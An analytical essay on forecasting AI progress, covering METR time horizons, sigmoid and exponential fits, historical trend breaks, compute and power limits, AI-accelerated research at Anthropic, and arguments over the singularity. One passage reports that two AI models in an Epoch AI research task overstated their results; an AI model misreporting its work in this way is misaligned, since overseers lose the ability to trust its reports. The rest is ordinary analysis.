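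When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. A sigmoid's growth rate is about 1 per unit of time far below its inflection point and about 0 far above it, so the growth rate of a product of sigmoids is roughly the number that have not yet flattened. With three sigmoids, a doubling time of four months lengthens to six when the first flattens and to twelve when the second does, and growth stops after the third. Over any short stretch the curve looks exponential, and someone who extends it will be wrong when the last sigmoid flattens.

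The theorem assumes that progress has this form and doesn't establish that AI progress does. In the simplified version, doubling times can only lengthen, but METR's got shorter after 2024. The fitted model avoids this problem by treating reasoning as a new source of growth that contributes nothing until it is invented. Each technology can take over as the previous one slows, so total progress can stay close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart as long as new technologies keep arriving.

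Ge and colleagues' best point is that METR's trend continued through 2025 partly because reasoning models arrived when they did, so anyone who extends the line is also predicting further breakthroughs. They accept that this is reasonable, because breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but add that nothing guarantees the next one. The chart alone can't show whether one is coming, so a forecaster who wants to do better than the average rate of past breakthroughs has to know something about current research.

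### What METR measured next

On February 20, 2026, eleven days after the date on Ge and colleagues' paper, METR listed Claude Opus 4.6 with a horizon of more than 14 hours. On March 3, METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements, which lowered the figure to about 12 hours. Even the low end of METR's wide range for this model, five hours, was above the ceiling that the single sigmoid implied.

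The model that multiplies base and reasoning gave almost the same forecasts as METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, and predicted a plateau after that. February's result was far above both. Cotra had expected the longest horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours. She now thought it implausible that agents would still fail half of tasks of that length after ten more months, and guessed that the horizon on METR's kind of task would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

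In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR had explained in January that only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set were eight hours or longer. With so few long tasks, the chart can flatten or jump because of the tests alone.

METR therefore built longer and harder tasks, which gave the 27-hour horizon of November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues also reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. By Ge and colleagues' estimate, gains from reasoning should have begun to slow five months earlier.

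The figures of 12 hours in February and 27 in November come from different sets of tasks, and February's was very uncertain. The rise between them, little more than one doubling in nine months, is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown. A doubling time fitted to many models is more reliable than a comparison of two. Cotra's 100 hours looks too high, but the old tasks she based it on could not have confirmed or refuted it.

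### The seven-month trend was wrong too

People who extended METR's original line were also wrong, in the other direction. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025. At seven months per doubling, it would have doubled 2.9 times in the 20 months to November 2026, reaching about seven hours.

| Forecast for November 2026 | Time horizon | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| No change from March 2025 | 1 hour | 27 |
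| Ceiling implied by the single sigmoid | 3 to 4 hours | 7 to 9 |
| Doubling every seven months from March 2025 | about 7 hours | about 4 |
| Longest measured among public models | 27 hours | – |

The plain trend did best, but it was still off by a factor of four, which is a large error. With a doubling time of seven months, models would have reached 27 hours in December 2027, about 13 months later than they did. Growth over the whole period implies a doubling time of 4.2 months.

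The forecast was too low because the seven-month doubling time is an average over slow early years and fast recent ones. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, the doubling time since 2019 barely changed, at 196 days. But the recent pace of about tenfold growth a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same figure METR reported in November 2026. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, this pace would slow once companies were using a large share of their computing power for the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, but the slowdown had not yet appeared.

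### Did progress speed up in 2024?

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether the pace of AI progress had changed. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the data available up to a certain date, used each to predict the following months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. This method judged each curve only on results it had not been fitted to, which avoids one weakness of Ge and colleagues' comparison.

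Epoch AI compared ways of predicting four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning problems. On the first three, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. This supports Ge and colleagues' view that reasoning was a distinct source of growth, but not their estimate of when that growth would slow.

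None of Epoch AI's eight curves had a ceiling, so the exercise could not have favored a plateau. Several accelerating curves also did well, which means the data do not determine a precise rate. The split between reasoning and other models isn't clean either, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about the same time.

WeirdML results showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on training for those conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

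Errors in the human timings are unlikely to explain the growth in METR's horizons, since allowing for them barely changed the doubling time in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. METR counts only successful human attempts, so its task lengths leave out the time spent by people who tried and gave up. Allowing for those failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. But multiplying every horizon by 1.4 moves the trend line up by about half a doubling on a log scale without changing its slope.

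ErnestScribbler describes one bias that could affect the slope. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional. This would understate the horizons of recent models, and true growth would be faster than METR reported. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed is harder to check. Mowshowitz reports that METR also found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

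### Where models still do poorly

The skeptics' strongest current evidence comes from tasks with no answer key. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its own researchers judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

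*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports similar results on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six models tested, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

Reinforcement learning helps explain this gap. It rewards a model for correct answers, so it works best when a program can check them, as in coding and mathematics. It may take months to find out whether a research question is worth asking, and experts may disagree even then. The rapid rise on ARC-AGI-2 is likewise weak evidence about judgment, because each puzzle has a single correct grid that a computer can check.

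But a low score doesn't show that progress has stalled, because models that score low can still be improving. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, from a lower starting point. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability is good enough to support either "improving exponentially" or "hitting a wall". A skeptic can avoid that objection by making a claim about one kind of work, for example that METR's staff will still find no AI-designed test useful at the end of 2027.

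## What makes long trends stop, and does any of it apply to AI?

Lindy's law uses only a trend's age to estimate how much longer it will last, so it suits people who know nothing else about the trend. By that law, a bathtub that has been filling for ten minutes will probably fill for about ten more. Someone who can see how fast the water is rising and how far it is from the rim can work out when the tub will be full without the law.

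On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives the example of the air speed record. A smart engineer could have calculated where the last type of engine would reach its limit, and a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay to develop the next one. Alexander recommends the law only to people without such knowledge. For other trends that broke, we can also ask who could have predicted the break, and from what information.

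### Faster aircraft, and then no buyer

Propeller planes took the official speed record to 755 km/h in 1939. A jet reached 975 km/h in 1945, and by the mid-1950s jets had passed the speed of sound. In July 1976 an American SR-71 spy plane flew at 3,530 km/h, and no jet has officially beaten it in the fifty years since.

Alexander counts three or four generations of engine in this climb, each improving until it reached its limits and a better type replaced it. He considers the last to be the ramjet, which uses the plane's speed instead of a compressor to squeeze the incoming air. The SR-71's engine worked partly this way at top speed.

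Much of the limit comes from heat. When a fast aircraft brings the air in front of it to a stop, the temperature of that air, in kelvin, rises to

T × (1 + 0.2 × M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air and M is the aircraft's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. At high altitude T is about 217 kelvin, or −56 °C. The formula gives about 390 °C at Mach 3.2, roughly the SR-71's top speed, and about 1,500 °C at Mach 6, which is hotter than the melting point of nickel.

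Engineers knew all this decades before 1976. Faster flight was still possible, and the rocket-powered X-15 reached 7,274 km/h in 1967 on a flight lasting minutes. But these problems made each further increase in speed more expensive, while customers were losing interest. Satellites had taken over much of the spy planes' work. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land.

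Someone tracking the speed of all vehicles, not only jets, would have made a different forecast. Damien Broderick's *The Spike* (2001) describes how the US Air Force's research office plotted historical speeds in 1953. The curve implied that a machine could reach orbital speed within about four years, and the Moon soon after. Sputnik went into orbit in October 1957. The forecast worked because rockets took over where aircraft engines reached their limits, and because two superpowers were willing to pay for them. This trend also stopped. Apollo 10's crew traveled at about 39,900 km/h in 1969, and no crew has gone appreciably faster. NASA's share of federal spending had peaked at more than 4 percent in 1966, so someone watching the budget had several years' warning that the speed curve did not provide.

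### Energy use and clock speeds

Energy use per person in the United States grew by about 2 percent a year from 1950 to 1973, according to the Energy Information Administration. It peaked in the late 1970s and has since fallen by more than a fifth. The oil embargo of 1973 and a second oil shock in 1979 raised prices, and Congress responded with fuel economy standards. Some kinds of demand also had little room left to grow, since most households already had a car and central heating.

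The 1970 peak in US oil output was foreseeable. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert estimated how much recoverable oil the United States had and predicted that output would peak between about 1965 and 1970. His model was right about the oil he counted, but fracking later enlarged the supply, and output passed the 1970 record in 2018. US income per head more than doubled between 1973 and 2023 while energy use per person fell, so income kept growing after growth in one of its inputs had ended.

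Processor clock speeds, the number of cycles a chip performs per second, stopped for a reason that engineers could state exactly. The power a chip uses is roughly

power = C × V² × f

where C is the electrical capacitance it has to charge, V the voltage and f the clock speed. For decades, each new generation of chips shrank transistors by about 30 percent in length. Capacitance and voltage fell by 30 percent and clock speed could rise by 40 percent, so each transistor used half as much power. Each also took up half the area, and heat per square millimeter stayed constant. But below about one volt, transistors leak too much current when switched off. Once voltage stopped falling, power per transistor stayed the same while the number per square millimeter doubled, so every generation would have run twice as hot.

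In February 2001 Patrick Gelsinger of Intel warned a conference of chip designers that, if trends continued, chips would give off as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor by 2005. Intel canceled its planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 in 2004 and turned to putting several processors on one chip.

Moore's law, usually stated as the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years, continued despite years of announcements that it was ending. Gordon Moore titled a 2003 talk *No Exponential Is Forever: But "Forever" Can Be Delayed!* The table compares the no-change and trend-continuation defaults with what happened. Each trend forecast extends the growth of the preceding decades.

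| Quantity | No-change forecast | Trend forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air speed record, 1976 to 2026 | 3,530 km/h | about 28,000 km/h | 3,530 km/h |
| US energy use per person, 1973 to 2023 (million British thermal units) | 357 | about 950 | 279 |
| Fastest Intel desktop processor, 2004 to 2024 | 3.8 GHz | over 4,000 GHz | 6.2 GHz |
| Transistors on a leading chip, 2004 to 2022 | 125 million | 64 billion | 80 billion |

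The last row makes Moore's law look somewhat stronger than it was. The 2022 chip, Nvidia's H100, covers about seven times the area of the 2004 Pentium 4, and transistor density alone doubled only every 2.8 years. Three of the four trends were included because they broke, so the table can't show how often trends break. It does show how expensive it was to extend a trend after its original cause was gone.

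Gelsinger's warning was useful because he identified what would reach a limit, heat per square millimeter, and calculated how fast the industry was approaching it. People who predicted the end of Moore's law mostly argued that it could not last forever. A prediction that AI will stall deserves more weight if it names a specific limit and calculates how fast AI is approaching it.

### Computing power and electricity to 2030

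AI's main inputs are easier to measure than its capability. According to the Epoch AI figures that Alexander used to check Cotra's biological anchors forecast, the computing power used in training grew about 3.6-fold a year and the efficiency of methods grew about threefold. Together, these two sources account for the growth in effective compute.

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimates the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030.

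| Constraint | Largest feasible training run, relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 10,000 times |
| Chip production | 50,000 times |
| Training data | 80,000 times |
| Delays in passing data between chips | 1,000,000 times |

These are central estimates with wide ranges. Epoch AI put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year, or 10,000-fold in 6.6 years. A developer that kept this pace from GPT-4's release in March 2023 would reach the power limit in late 2029. The projection therefore supports extending the trend to about 2030, but gives little support for going further.

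Construction limits AI's power supply more than physics does. A 2025 study by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute projected that the largest training runs would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. A large nuclear reactor supplies about one gigawatt. The first one-gigawatt campuses for a single AI company were due in 2026, according to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. No known law of physics sets a ceiling near present AI capabilities, since the human brain runs on about 20 watts.

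Progress can continue even if one input grows more slowly. Suppose growth in training compute fell from 3.6-fold to 1.5-fold a year while methods kept improving threefold. Effective compute would then grow 4.5-fold a year instead of nearly 11-fold, which is about 63 percent of the old pace on a logarithmic scale. If growth in the time horizon slowed by the same proportion, the horizon would double every 5.7 months instead of every 3.6. The actual slowdown would probably be larger, because researchers need computing power to test new methods.

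### Who pays for the next generation?

Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* (2025) projected that, on current trends, frontier models at the end of the decade would need investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the cost of the largest training runs was growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, if the largest run cost $200 billion in 2030, the largest in 2032 would cost more than $1 trillion. This rising cost is the closest parallel with supersonic aircraft, where the next step was possible but nobody would fund it.

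AI differs so far in having customers, whose spending buys more computing power. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026. But he also explains that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and that in such a mixture the combined growth rate rises even if neither company's does. If one company earns 9 and triples every year while another earns 1 and grows tenfold, their total goes from 10 to 37, 181 and 1,243, growing 3.7-fold, then 4.9-fold, then 6.9-fold. The total keeps accelerating only while the faster company holds its pace. A company with $50 billion of yearly revenue that grew tenfold two more times would earn $5 trillion a year, about a sixth of the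 US economy.

Companies are also borrowing to pay for AI, and in November 2026 the Bank of England warned that this debt was adding to risks in the financial system, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It thought share prices depended on AI producing the expected profits.

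Debt can end a trend quickly. A power shortage develops over years and is visible in construction plans, but lenders can change their minds in a few weeks. Existing data centers would keep running, so a credit crunch would hold computing power near its current level rather than reduce it. It could happen with no technical limit in sight, and forecasters could not see it coming from METR's chart.

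### Text runs out, and other data replaces it

Pretraining needs text, and the supply of human-written text is limited. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the public stock at about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and projects that developers will have used all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032 if trends continue.

Like Hubbert's, this forecast divides a known stock by a known rate of use, so it is only as good as the assumption that no new supply appears. Since then, developers have turned to text generated by models, material commissioned from experts, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where a model produces its own training data by attempting the problems. These supplies have limits too. Problems with checkable answers are plentiful in mathematics and programming but scarce in most other work, and recent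 progress fits that pattern.

Reinforcement learning also led to the most specific prediction of a slowdown. Suppose it uses 1 percent of a developer's training compute, and in one year the developer increases reinforcement learning compute 40-fold while total training compute grows fourfold. Its share rises to 10 percent. If the developer does this again the next year, the share reaches 100 percent, only two years after the start. Reinforcement learning compute can then grow no faster than the total, and the gains from raising its share end.

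*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* made an early version of the argument when Grok 4 and possibly GPT-5 had almost brought reinforcement learning up to the scale of pretraining. It concluded that the catch-up would move the long-run trend forward by less than a year and then stop helping. In early 2026, other forecasters estimated a gain of closer to two years and expected the old seven-month doubling time to return in 2026 or 2027.

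The arithmetic is sound, but the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. One likely reason is that renewed gains from pretraining, like the rocket in 1957, kept the overall trend going while an older source of growth may have been fading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began improving again with GPT-5.3. The prediction could still come true in 2027.

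### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The limits discussed so far would all slow the trend, but AI could also speed it up by doing some of the research. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed evidence that this has begun. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a small team spent eleven weeks with internal data and held about fifteen interviews. The team found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

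The figure depends on METR's choices, and different reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores may understate what its models could do, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR's overall judgment was a doubling, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

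According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, including the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check METR's finding that no bottleneck would prevent further acceleration. He also reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Doubling overall progress requires speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works through the steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

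Progress comes from training compute and from better methods, and their growth rates add. If methods supply a share s of the total and compute growth doesn't change, doubling the total requires multiplying progress in methods by 1 + 1/s, which is 3 if methods supply half of the total and 2.5 if they supply two-thirds. Better methods require both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, so that output follows the square root of each, tripling it through labor alone takes nine times as much labor. Cotra allows for uncertainty and gets a range of four to nine. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

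Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that Anthropic would not have left its experiments short of computing power. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, the company has every reason to buy more chips to test them. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

To triple progress with research compute unchanged, labor must rise about sevenfold. If both rise together, each needs only to triple, and labor accounts for 55 percent of the gain. Multiplying that by METR's 80 percent gives AI labor a share of about 44 percent, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which is a separate budget from research compute, so the two findings are compatible. If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration depends heavily on spending, and the limits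 on money and power apply to it too.

Anthropic's own figures also suggest bottlenecks. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reports that its engineers produce eight times as much code as they used to, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, shows how an eightfold gain can shrink. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

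1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. With p at 60 percent and s at 8, that is 2.1. Even infinitely fast code would give only 2.5, unless AI also took over part of the remaining 40 percent. Under Tadepalli's equation, by contrast, more labor always helps. Whether AI research resembles the equation or Amdahl's law is one of the main cruxes between people who expect a runaway acceleration and people who expect a single step up.

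### OpenAI's loss curve

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's base models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) fell about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second.

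The difference between the two slopes may be due as much to the slow early period as to the fast recent one. *gw's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research all at once. On this account, the faster fall since February is a catch-up that ordinary human effort could explain. Averaging the two slopes over the roughly four years gives a fall of about 0.047 a year, twice the earlier rate.

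There are also doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects an artifact and that OpenAI acknowledges it has little held-out data. The ECI, which covers the finished models, shows no comparable break. METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use extra output, which might explain the mismatch, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The loss data are good evidence that pretraining has not stalled, and weaker evidence that AI is the cause.

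### Evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration

Google DeepMind looked for a similar speed-up and did not find one. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company said in October that AI wrote most of its production code, yet its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organizational investment. But in an interview published at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile without the underlying data, and some companies may be further along than others.

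Epoch AI ran a more direct test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It gave AI models a budget of thousands of dollars for experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. One task is a small sample, and the newer models show how hard it is to test AI on a method it doesn't already know. Still, AI did poorly at inventing methods, the step that a self-sustaining acceleration most depends on.

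There is also a general reason for research to slow. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, the productivity of research was halving about every 13 years. Their model is

growth rate of A = c × S / A^β

where A is the level of the technology, S the research effort, c a constant, and β the speed at which ideas get harder to find. They estimated β at about 0.2 for chips, so each doubling of density made researchers 13 percent less productive. For the economy as a whole it was about 3.1, and each doubling of productivity cut research productivity by 88 percent.

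AI changes the model if better technology (A) also increases research effort (S). Suppose S is proportional to A^k, so each doubling of A multiplies research effort by 2^k. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(k − β), so growth speeds up as the technology improves if k is greater than β and slows down if k is smaller. With β as low as it was for chips, even a weak feedback would be enough to speed up growth. With β at 3.1, each doubling of the technology would have to multiply research effort more than eightfold.

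Nobody has a firm value of β for AI. Estimating it requires knowing how fast AI methods have improved, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some statistical assumptions could shift those estimates nearly tenfold. Some of the gains that researchers credit to better algorithms may also come from better data. METR's doubling is evidence that k has been large enough at Anthropic for about a year, provided AI caused the doubling. A feedback loop can speed up progress for a while and then weaken if experiments or money fail to keep up.

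### Stopping on purpose

People sometimes end a trend because they no longer want it. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, and the Soviet Union tested one of about 50 million tons in 1961, which is nearly twelve doublings in 16 years. No country has exploded a larger one, although physics allows it. Military planners had little use for bigger bombs as missiles became more accurate, and a 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere.

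The leaders of AI companies now propose something like this for AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Anthropic was then improving its own models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record partly as a basis for pacing. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal, in which developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, published his company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. He noted that loss leaves out reinforcement learning,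 so a developer could respect a limit on loss and still make more capable models.

A voluntary slowdown is difficult because the fastest developer sets the frontier. Anthropic has said that it would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would only change who leads. Tom's Hardware, which reported this earlier in 2026, thought a joint pause was obviously not going to happen. No common limit is in force, though OpenAI and Anthropic have since published data that one would need, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has pointed to the White House Accords, under which AI developers agreed to establish safety standards.

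A forecaster can estimate the chance of a deliberate slowdown separately. The AI Futures Project's dates in 2027 assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 50 percent chance by a certain date without a slowdown, a 20 percent chance that an effective slowdown comes first, and a 10 percent chance of reaching the milestone by that date despite the slowdown. The overall chance is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10, or 42 percent. The probability of a slowdown should probably rise with the speed of progress, since alarming results would persuade governments and companies to act.

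A slowdown could also be hard to detect, or could seem to happen when it hasn't. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when the data include its unreleased models. If companies kept their strongest models for internal use, a chart of public models would flatten while capability kept rising.

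## Who bears the burden of proof?

Arguments about AI progress often end with each side telling the other to prove its case. "The burden of proof is on you" can mean that the other person has to argue next, that their claim starts out improbable, or that everyone should act as if the claim were false until someone establishes it. A person who says this can be right in one of these senses and wrong in the others.

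### What the phrase means in court

Lawyers have had to distinguish these meanings. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) takes an example from the American jurist John Henry Wigmore. A owns a property and wants M to invest in it, while B wants M to keep the money. M will invest only if convinced that the property would be profitable. If nobody gives M any reasons, M keeps the money, as B wants, so A carries what Wigmore called the "risk of nonpersuasion". What M does while in doubt doesn't make the property a bad investment, and B doesn't have to show that it is one.

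As the paper's conversation continues, A reports that a town planner expects property values to rise, B points out that the planner is A's brother-in-law, and A replies that many other experts agree. After each remark, whoever would lose if the conversation ended there has a reason to speak. Lawyers call this need to respond the tactical burden, and it can shift between the parties many times. The burden of persuasion stays with one party throughout a trial, and the law sets how convincing that party's case must be. Civil cases usually require a preponderance of the evidence, and criminal cases require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

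In the AI debate, skeptics have to respond to METR's chart of time horizons. If they argue that the growth of reinforcement learning must soon slow, trend forecasters have to respond to that. But no judge assigned the burden of persuasion at the start, so each side says the other has it. The paper reports that one critic summarized the resulting style of argument as "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong".

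### Is "never" harder to defend than "not yet"?

Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that AI capabilities will *never* reach a given scary level. He demands that they offer a model of AI progress or accept Lindy's law. That is fair, because "never" is a strong claim. It is true only if the present trend stops below that level and no later method restarts the growth.

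The table shows how much the wording matters. It starts from the 27-hour time horizon of November 2026, assumes the slower, seven-month doubling time, and uses Gott's formula to estimate how long a seven-year-old trend will last.

| Claim | Chance under Lindy's law |
|---|---|
| Growth lasts two more years | 78% |
| The horizon reaches one working month (167 hours) | at least 82% |
| The horizon never reaches one working month | at most 18% |
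| The horizon reaches five working years (10,000 hours) | at least 58% |
| The horizon never reaches five working years | at most 42% |

The "at least" and "at most" are needed because a horizon that stops doubling every seven months could still reach the level later through slower growth. These figures cover only tasks like METR's, and a scary level of some other ability could be much further away.

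Someone who says that growth might end within two years needs no special evidence, since Lindy's law already implies a 22 percent chance of that, but someone who says it will end needs a reason. To claim that AI will never complete a month-long task, a forecaster needs to identify a limit below that level. Gelsinger could identify such a limit for clock speeds because he could calculate the heat. A trend forecaster who is certain that AI will reach a level by a given year also needs an argument, since Lindy's law doesn't justify certainty in either direction.

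### Chalmers's argument from extension

A more ambitious case against the doubters comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued in three steps that superintelligence will arrive:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, before long.
2. If so, there will soon afterward be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If so, there will soon afterward be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

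Each step includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as nuclear war, loss of interest or a deliberate ban.

For the second step, Chalmers relies on what he calls an extendible method, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but there is no obvious way to improve it to get more intelligent children. Machine learning is probably extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. So if it produces human-level AI, more intelligent AI should follow. The third step repeats the reasoning, with each system designing a more intelligent successor.

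Setting out the premises shows what a doubter has to deny, which puts the tactical burden on the doubter. But Chalmers defined defeaters narrowly, because the conclusion would be nearly trivial if the term covered anything that could prevent superintelligence. Someone who says that research will get harder is therefore denying a premise rather than naming a defeater. The premise is the "proportionality thesis" that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers agrees that denying it is perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument.

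The total gain in intelligence depends heavily on this thesis. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, the 49th generation is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But Chalmers also describes a case of diminishing returns, in which a gain of 10 percent leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The total gain then never exceeds about 21 percent, however many generations there are.

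He offers little support for the thesis. He points out that a fairly small gap in design ability, between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person, made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. David Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also concerns design ability rather than intelligence, and some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Thorstad is right that one early example can't show that returns will hold up over dozens of generations.

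Chalmers also did not intend his argument to support a forecast for the next few years. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon" within decades. In 2010 he thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within 30 years. He doubted that hardware trends were a good guide, because he thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms.

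### Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence

Thorstad makes the best case for putting the burden on people who predict fast growth. He starts from the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and defines an extraordinary claim as one that has a low probability before the evidence comes in. He applies this to the claim that AI's intelligence will grow exponentially or faster until it exceeds ours by as much as ours exceeds a mouse's. He thinks people should give this claim little credence until its defenders provide many excellent reasons for it, and that it isn't enough to show that such growth is physically possible or that a few considerations suggest it.

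He uses world population to illustrate why a period of fast growth doesn't prove that the growth will continue. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model that fitted past growth implied an infinite population by 2026. The acceleration did not last, and in 2026 there are a little over 8 billion people.

Thorstad also doubts that intelligence has been growing exponentially. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure that did rise exponentially, and wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible one.

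Ten months later, METR published a candidate, the time horizon, which has grown exponentially since 2019. Thorstad could reply that the length of a task isn't an amount of intelligence. The ECI, which rises by roughly equal steps each year, looks more like his linear gains. This dispute about units matters for whether AI will become "a thousand times more intelligent than a person", but not for whether an AI system will complete half of a set of month-long tasks.

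Thorstad's case is therefore much stronger against unlimited growth than against a few more years of it. He says that diminishing returns to research may not seriously threaten progress that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". A reader can accept all his arguments and still expect the time horizon to double several more times.

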